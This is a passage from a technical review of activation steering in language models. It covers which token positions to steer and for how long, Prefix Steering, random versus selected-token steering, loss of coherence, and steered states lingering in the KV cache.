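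Early in the written solution, probes predicted with above-chance accuracy whether the final answer would be correct. By the end, their AUROC was about 0.94.

Nwadike and colleagues then steered at several kinds of token, such as the first number in a calculation, the operator, the result, and the point where the model backtracks. They computed directions with probes and differences in means, and trained vectors directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They also varied which part of the network they steered, the steering strength, and the number of steered attention heads.

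None of these choices improved the answers consistently. In the tests on attention heads, steering corrected at most 5 of 256 answers. A difference-in-means vector corrected 5 but made 4 correct answers wrong, while a trained vector made 3 wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

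The vectors did affect the output, since they also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model went back. They probably failed because no single direction can supply the right next calculation, which differs from problem to problem. Sentiment is an easier target because the same push towards favourable words is useful in many texts. The experiment used one tiny model and steered during its written solution, after the prompt, so it is weak evidence of how well sentiment vectors work in a prompt. It does show that a late position with excellent probe accuracy can be a poor place to steer, even after a thorough search over other settings.

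### Designing a fair test of position

No published experiment seems to have moved one sentiment vector from token to token through a prompt while tuning its strength at each position. Such a test would need to separate the effect of position from the effects of layer, strength, number of tokens and the source of the vector. A researcher could run it as follows:

1. **Use the same vector everywhere.** A vector may work best at the position it came from, so she should run the whole test once with a vector from the adjective and once with one from the full stop. If the last token is better with both, the source of the vector is a less likely explanation.
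2. **Steer the same number of tokens.** She could add the vector to one token at a time, such as "The", "but", the adjective, the full stop and the last token of the prompt. If she wants to steer longer stretches, she should compare the first four tokens with the last four.
3. **Test every position at several layers.** The layers should run from the bottom of the network to the top, because a fixed upper layer favours the last token.
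4. **Tune the strength separately for each position.** The states at two tokens may have different lengths, so the same $\alpha$ can saturate one and barely change the other. The useful measure is $\beta = \alpha\|r\|/\|h_i\|$. For a vector at right angles to the state, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 raises its share from 0.10 to 0.995, which covers nearly the whole range.
5. **Repeat everything with random vectors.** These should have the same length as the sentiment vector and go to the same tokens and layers. Differences in means between randomly divided reviews make a stricter control than arbitrary directions, because they point in directions along which the model's states normally vary.

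As with extraction positions, she should choose the settings on a selection set and report the effect on new prompts. She should also try the same number of settings at every position and apply the same limit on side effects. Otherwise, a position could appear best only because she allowed more side effects there.

Experiments that compare positions should use the same large set of prompts for each position. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.034) between how similar two prompts' difference vectors were and how similarly the prompts responded to steering. With only a few prompts, one position could therefore look better by chance. Comparing positions within each prompt removes much of the variation between prompts.

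Experiments should measure input and output sentiment separately, and should again vary the answer labels for input sentiment between prompts. Varying the labels matters most when the vector is added at the last token, where it can simply make one answer word more likely.

Two checks can reveal programming mistakes. Adding the vector at a token must leave the states of all earlier tokens unchanged, and adding it after the last attention layer must not affect the next-word prediction unless the chosen token is the last one. If either check fails, the vector was added in the wrong place.

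If the early position does worse, the pattern of results can help explain why:

| Result at the early position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Works in lower layers but not in upper ones | Too few attention layers remain |
| Levels off at a small effect in every layer | Later tokens pay it little attention, or the heads transform the vector into something irrelevant |
| Works when the later words are neutral but not when they have the opposite sentiment | The later words outweigh the vector |
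| Has no more effect than a random vector | The vector does not steer sentiment from that token |

To tell these cases apart, some prompts should have neutral words after the steered token, and others should have words that contradict the vector. Inserting 10, 100 or 1,000 neutral tokens before the answer would also show how quickly the effect of an early vector fades with distance.

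## Steering while the model writes: which tokens, and for how long

Contrastive Activation Addition adds a steering vector at every token after the prompt, so a 500-token reply receives about 500 additions. A researcher can also stop much earlier. The shortest intervention that acts directly on the reply is a single addition at the last prompt token.

### The last prompt token and what it passes on

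The last prompt token can attend to the whole prompt, and its vector directly determines the first token of the reply. Steering it, like steering an early token, also alters keys and values that stay in the KV cache for the rest of the reply.

If steering starts at the last prompt token and lasts for five tokens, it covers that token and the first four tokens of the reply, so it directly affects the predictions of the reply's first five tokens. The model predicts the sixth from an unsteered token. From then on, steering can affect the reply only through the steered states in the cache or the words already written. For example, if the vector makes a reply to a furious customer open with "Thank you for telling us", the model would probably stay courteous even if the cache contained no steered states.

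A researcher can test separately whether the effect of steering carries forward through the words already written or through the cache. To test the words, she adds the first ten words of a steered reply after the prompt and lets the model continue with steering off. The model computes the whole cache without steering, so any remaining effect comes from the words. To test the cache, she steers the last prompt token but makes the reply begin with ten words from an unsteered run. Any effect after those words must have started in the cache.

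Ardoin and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that steering can act through the words the model writes, since a steered model's text was enough to bring the original model's vectors closer to the steering vector. But they steered every token of that text, so steering only a few tokens may not have the same effect.

Steering also cannot affect later tokens through the cache in layers below the steered one. Their states in those layers depend only on the text, so steering can change them only by changing which words the model writes.

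### Prefix Steering

In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu tested a brief intervention called Prefix Steering, which adds an existing steering vector over a short span starting at the last prompt token. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of their five tasks were refusing harmful requests, replying with positive sentiment and replying politely. The other two required the final answer to a maths problem in either a LaTeX box or plain text.

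The sentiment vector was a difference in means at the last prompt token, computed from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The models then received negative sentences, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite judged whether each reply was clearly positive. Because the vector came from differences in input sentiment but the test measured output sentiment, a cheerful reply that misread the review would count as a success.

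For the answer formats, the steering vector was the difference in activations between the same 50 problems with and without a format instruction. The settings were chosen on another 50 problems and tested on 400.

They measured damage as lost accuracy on other work. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks, and the MATH-500 maths problems themselves for the formats. For each model and behaviour, they tried nine layers and several strengths on 50 examples. Among the combinations that retained at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy, they kept the one with the most control.

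Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and usually reduced accuracy less, though steering every token gave stronger control in some settings. Zhu and Zhu plot these scores without tabulating them, so there is no single figure for how much control was kept. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. The sentiment prompt was a single sentence asking for clearly positive sentiment, so steering has no obvious advantage for that task.

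The format results are the best evidence that a brief intervention can have a lasting effect. Steering ended after the first few tokens of an output that could run to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and answer, but it still affected the format of the final answer. Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell from their experiments whether cached states or written words carried the effect. The model might, for example, mention the format early in its reasoning and later follow what it wrote.

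Their choice of strengths may have made full steering look worse than it is. They scaled the added vector to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 times the typical length of a state. If the vector is at right angles to the state, the normalised state's component along it is about 0.10 at a scale of 0.1 and 0.71 at a scale of 1. Full steering may work best somewhere between these scales, whereas steering a single token probably still works at 1. This objection applies less to COAST, a second method they tested, which turns a state towards the steering direction without changing its length. They tried COAST at five angles from 10 to 90 degrees, and short spans again compared well with full steering.

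Steering a short span also saves computation. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, a post on PrOSV, points out that steering only prompt tokens adds work just once, while the model processes the prompt.

### Trading positions for strength

A stronger push at one position can partly replace weaker pushes at many. Suppose $\alpha r$ is added at every position in a set $S$, and a later token gives position $i$ the attention weight $a_i$. To match the combined effect by steering only position $j$, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength

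$$\alpha^* = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If ten positions get equal attention, steering one of them at strength 10 has the same effect as steering all ten at strength 1. If attention is unequal, the required strength also depends on which positions are steered. For example, if two positions get a quarter and three quarters of the attention, matching the effect of steering both at strength $\alpha$ takes $4\alpha$ at the first alone or about $1.33\alpha$ at the second alone.

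The match is exact for a single attention head if the states are fixed and steering doesn't change the attention weights, but the two outputs differ if the weights change. Part of the error bound grows with $\alpha^2 + (\alpha^*)^2$, which is 101 in the example with ten positions. The actual error may be smaller, but the bound shows why the replacement is safer for small strengths.

Normalisation, which the derivation leaves out, also makes one large addition less effective than several small ones with the same total length. Suppose each state has a length of 100 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length 20 at ten positions gives it a share of 0.196 in each normalised state, or 1.96 in total. Adding one of length 200 at a single position gives a share of 0.89, less than half that total. For smaller additions, of length 1 at ten positions or length 10 at one,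 the totals are almost equal, at 0.100 and 0.0995.

Zhu and Zhu checked the rule in OLMo 3 7B by comparing steering at 128 positions, each at a strength of 0.1, with steering at a single position at several strengths. The predicted strength gave the smallest average difference in attention output of those they tried. It would be 12.8 if all 128 positions received equal attention.

Matching the attention outputs of full steering doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because full steering also adds the vector to the newest token, whose state produces the next word. No change at an earlier position can reproduce that direct effect. An exact match may also be undesirable, because it could reproduce the damage that full steering does. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their steering strengths by testing them on the tasks.

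### What prompting does to the states of a reply

An instruction such as "Reply cheerfully" comes before the reply and still affects all of it. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under similar assumptions, steering one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token.

The steered token has to do the work of both. If the existing token has an unnormalised attention weight of $a_t$ and a value of $v_t$, and the added one has $a_p$ and $v_p$, the steered token needs

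$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

Suppose the existing token has a weight of 1 and a sentiment value of 0, the instruction token has a weight of 3 and a value of +2, and the other tokens have a total weight of 6 and a value of 0. With the instruction, the head adds $3 \times 2 / 10 = 0.6$ along the sentiment direction. A single steered token with a weight of 4 and a value of +1.5 also adds $4 \times 1.5 / 10 = 0.6$.

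The proof requires a direction that changes the token's key without changing its value, and it covers only one head at a time. Different heads may need different vectors, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where no single vector works for both. Longer instructions make the match harder to keep as the reply goes on.

The behavioural tests used ordinary difference-in-means vectors, not the vectors from the proof. The main text describes the two kinds as highly correlated, but the appendix reports only partial alignment, and only for safety in one model. The proof therefore makes it plausible that brief steering can work, but it doesn't explain why it worked in these tests.

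*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measures how an instruction changes a model's vectors at each token of a reply. The model wrote a reply with the instruction, then processed that same reply with and without it. The reply's words are identical in both runs, so the difference between the vectors at each token comes from the instruction alone.

In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic shifted some tokens strongly and barely affected others, so adding the same vector at every token imitates prompting poorly. Stopping the steering after the last prompt token might imitate it better, since later tokens can attend to the steered state to different degrees. Making the same measurement on replies written under Prefix Steering could test this.

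Heyman and Vandeputte instead train a small function to set the strength at each token from that token's own vector:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)\, r.$$

If $w \cdot h_i + b$ is 1.5 at one token and −0.3 at the next, steering adds $1.5\,\alpha r$ at the first token and nothing at the second. Training on replies in which the instruction worked adjusts $w$, $b$ and $r$ so that the steered vectors resemble those the instruction produces. Training can instead adjust them to make the prompted reply more likely, which can work better for properties that don't fit a single direction.

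Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when the text had to stay coherent, and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. In related work, *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its interventions on what a prompt contributes to attention, according to Zhu and Zhu.

Other rules set the strength without imitating a prompt. Zhu and Zhu tested two of them in OLMo 3 7B:

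- **Dynamic activation composition** computes the next-word probabilities with and without strong steering and uses the KL divergence between them as the strength, up to a limit of 2. If steering would change two equally likely words to 90% and 10%, the strength is 0.51. If it would change 98% and 2% to 97% and 3%, the strength is only 0.002.
- **Adaptive activation steering** uses a probe that scores how far the current state already shows the property, from 0 to 1. The strength is 12 times the missing part, so a score of 0.9 gives 1.2 and a score of 0.2 gives 9.6.

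They also reduce the strength gradually, either linearly or exponentially. The exponential version falls to 37% of full strength after 128 tokens, but over a 512-token reply it applies as much total steering as about 126 tokens at full strength, so it is far from brief. Several of these rules gave more control than steering a short span in some tasks, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

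### Random tokens, opening tokens and chosen tokens

Any rule for choosing which tokens to steer should beat steering the same number of tokens at random. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues tested random choice by steering each token with a fixed probability (*A Coin Flip Per Token*, 2026). They built their steering vectors using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned features. For each steering vector, they added up the directions of the ten features whose average activity differed most between texts with and without a given property.

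The experiments used LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. The models had to continue toxic text less toxically, or continue neutral text in a way that expressed fear or sadness. In LLaMA, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens achieved over 75% of the gain from steering every token.

The experimenters also tried steering a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start, but only in a random share of the texts. Their description places the block in the prompt, although the reported share of generated tokens fits a block at the start of the continuation. The table gives some of the results for Gemma, as changes in a classifier's probability:

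| Steered tokens | Share of tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32, in 90% of texts | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64, in 50% of texts | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| Random | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64, in 90% of texts | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

For toxicity, steering a random half of the tokens had 90% of the effect of steering a random 87%. For fear, it had only 43% of the effect. How many tokens can be skipped without losing much of the effect evidently depends on the property.

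Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering random tokens works better than steering the opening block at the same nominal probability. When the share of steered tokens is equal, they find that the better method depends on the task. But half the texts in the third row received no steering. If those texts didn't change, toxicity in the other half fell by about 0.22 and fear rose by about 0.18, with 52% of their tokens steered. Steering a random 49% of tokens lowered toxicity by 0.24 and raised fear by 0.11. Among steered texts, steering the opening tokens therefore seems about as effective as steering random ones for toxicity and more effective for fear. The reported spreads are 0.02 to 0.03, so only the difference for fear is clear.

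These comparisons used the strength that suited full steering, so steering fewer tokens also weakened the total push, and less damage to the text is expected. When the experimenters tuned the strength for fear separately, the best value rose as the share of steered tokens fell. This matches the direction of the rule for trading positions for strength.

A follow-up paper, *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), compared choosing tokens at random with several other selection methods, using the same vector, strength and number of steered tokens for each. The simplest new method, contrastive feature projection (CFP), measures how far each token's vector already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that score lowest.

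The second method, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. If $\hat s_t$ is the current token's score and $s^*$ the target, it computes the shortfall $e_t$, a running average of past shortfalls $\bar e_t$, and the probability $p_t$ of steering the token:

$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\gamma)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \gamma\, e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t.$$

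The method keeps $p_t$ between 0 and 1. As an invented example, let $p_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$ and $\kappa_i = \gamma = 0.2$. If the text has been exactly on target and then falls short by 2 at a single token, the probability is 48%. By the fifth token in a row with the same shortfall, the probability is 67%. CLABS therefore applies more of its steering to long stretches of text that lack the property than to single words.

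Of the methods for choosing which tokens to steer, CFP and CLABS had the largest effect for all three targets in both models. At the smallest token budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random choice, and CLABS did best. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS reached 89% to 92% of full steering's effect on fear and sadness. Selecting tokens therefore works better than steering a random subset, provided that the signal used to select them concerns the wanted property. Steering the tokens where the model was most uncertain about the next word did no better than random choice when few tokens could be steered.

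The selected tokens also caused less damage. Eshraghi and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B ordinary instructions while steering it away from toxicity. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each reply with an unsteered one. With half the tokens steered, the results were:

| Steered tokens | Preferred to unsteered reply (GPT-5-mini / Sonnet) | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
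| None | – | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| Random half | 50.1% / 52.3% | 30.2 | 0.04 |
| Most uncertain half | 54.0% / 54.0% | 28.1 | 0.03 |
| Half chosen by CFP | 57.1% / 56.4% | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| Half chosen by CLABS | 56.2% / 55.6% | 23.9 | 0.01 |
| All | 43.2% / 44.9% | 41.2 | 0.09 |

CFP and CLABS are too close in this table to rank, so the benefit of retaining information from earlier tokens is limited to small budgets. It is also unclear why steering away from toxicity would improve replies to ordinary instructions.

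CFP and CLABS measure the score at the steered layer before adding the vector, so earlier steering can affect it only by changing the words the model has written. They can't detect the effects of earlier steering that have built up in the cache above that layer.

Eshraghi and colleagues analyse the stability of CLABS with a simple model in which a fixed fraction of the score's deviation carries over from each token to the next. If that fraction is 0.9, 35% of a single push's effect remains after ten tokens and almost none after 100. The lasting effect on answer formats in Prefix Steering doesn't fit such rapid fading, unless a behaviour can continue after the score has returned to normal.

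### Properties spread over a long reply

The patching experiments on film reviews compared the logits of a few possible next words. That measure suits a one-word answer, but no single word determines whether a 300-word reply is cheerful. Researchers can extend patching to whole replies to find where the model controls such a property.

She starts with a cheerful reply $y^+$ and a gloomy reply $y^-$ to the same message $x$, of similar length. She then measures how much more likely the model finds the cheerful one:

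$$D = \sum_t \log P(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+) - \sum_t \log P(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-).$$

Next she runs the model on the message with an instruction to be cheerful and saves the output of one attention head at the last prompt token. She patches this output into a run where the instruction is replaced by one that differs only in tone, so that the token positions match, and computes $D$ again. Repeating this for other heads and positions shows which ones mediate the instruction's effect on the reply.

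Suppose the cheerful reply has 100 tokens, and a patch raises the log probability of five of them by 1 each and of the other 95 by 0.02 each, while leaving the gloomy reply unchanged. $D$ then rises by 6.9, of which 1.9 comes from the 95 small changes, each easy to miss on its own. A measure based only on the first token would change by 1 if that token were one of the five, and by 0.02 otherwise.

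Plotting the change token by token also shows how long the effect lasts. If it disappears after the first sentence, the patch changes only the tone of the opening. Because both replies are fixed in advance, this test can't show whether the patch affects later text by changing the words the model writes earlier. To measure that, the researcher also has to let the model write freely and rate the beginning, middle and end of each reply separately.

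### Loss of coherence

The first signs of too much steering are usually repetition, broken grammar or a change of subject. In one fear example, the prompt was "Keep in mind this". Without steering, Gemma or LLaMA (the paper doesn't specify which) continued with a programming tutorial. When every token was steered, it described a walk in the woods after a bear attack and ended with the sentence "But I don still coming back into the forest every day." The classifier's probability of fear rose from 0.018 to 0.98, even though the text had changed subject and its grammar had broken down.

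A few words such as "I'm scared" can be enough for an emotion classifier to label a whole reply as fearful. Tests that rely on these classifiers therefore favour sparse steering, because steering a handful of tokens can produce those words while the rest of the text stays neutral. Someone who wants to change the sentiment of a whole reply should also have people or a language model judge it sentence by sentence.

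Perplexity detects many kinds of damage but can miss repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Counting repeated sequences is therefore useful too. Accuracy on unrelated questions, as in the MMLU-Pro tests, can reveal damage in text that still reads well.

Eshraghi and colleagues used three simple safeguards. They restored each steered vector to its original length, limited its component along the steering direction and penalised repeated words. In a test on Gemma, these steps lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third. The team used them in all its main experiments, so those experiments don't show how sparse steering performs without them.

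### Steered states left in the cache

In a conversation, the software normally keeps the cache from one turn to the next. If it steers every token of the replies, the altered keys and values stay in the cache for all later turns and can influence the model even after steering stops.

Suppose each user message has 50 tokens, each reply has 200, and a researcher steers every reply token. No cached tokens are steered when the model begins its first reply, but when it begins its tenth, 1,800 of the 2,300 are, or 78%. A strength tuned on single replies may then be too high, because each new addition combines with the effects that attention brings in from earlier steered tokens. If she steers only the last prompt token of each turn, only nine cached tokens are steered at that point, or 0.4%.

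The contamination can also affect how the model processes new messages. The tokens of the customer's next complaint can attend to the steered states of the previous reply, so a vector meant to make the output courteous may also make the model represent the complaint as less negative. The model's next reply may then treat the complaint too lightly.

Typical signs are replies that become less coherent from turn to turn at a constant steering strength, or a tone that persists after steering is turned off. The tone could also persist because a model tends to continue in the style of the earlier text. To check, the researcher can run the same conversation text through the model again without steering and compare the next reply with one generated from the old cache. Since the text is the same in both cases, any systematic difference is due to the steered states in the old cache.

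Recomputing the cache in this way before each turn also removes the contamination, but it requires processing the conversation again. The software should keep steered and unsteered caches separate. Many serving systems reuse the cache of a prompt that several users share, so a vector added to that prompt for one user could otherwise affect the replies to all the others.
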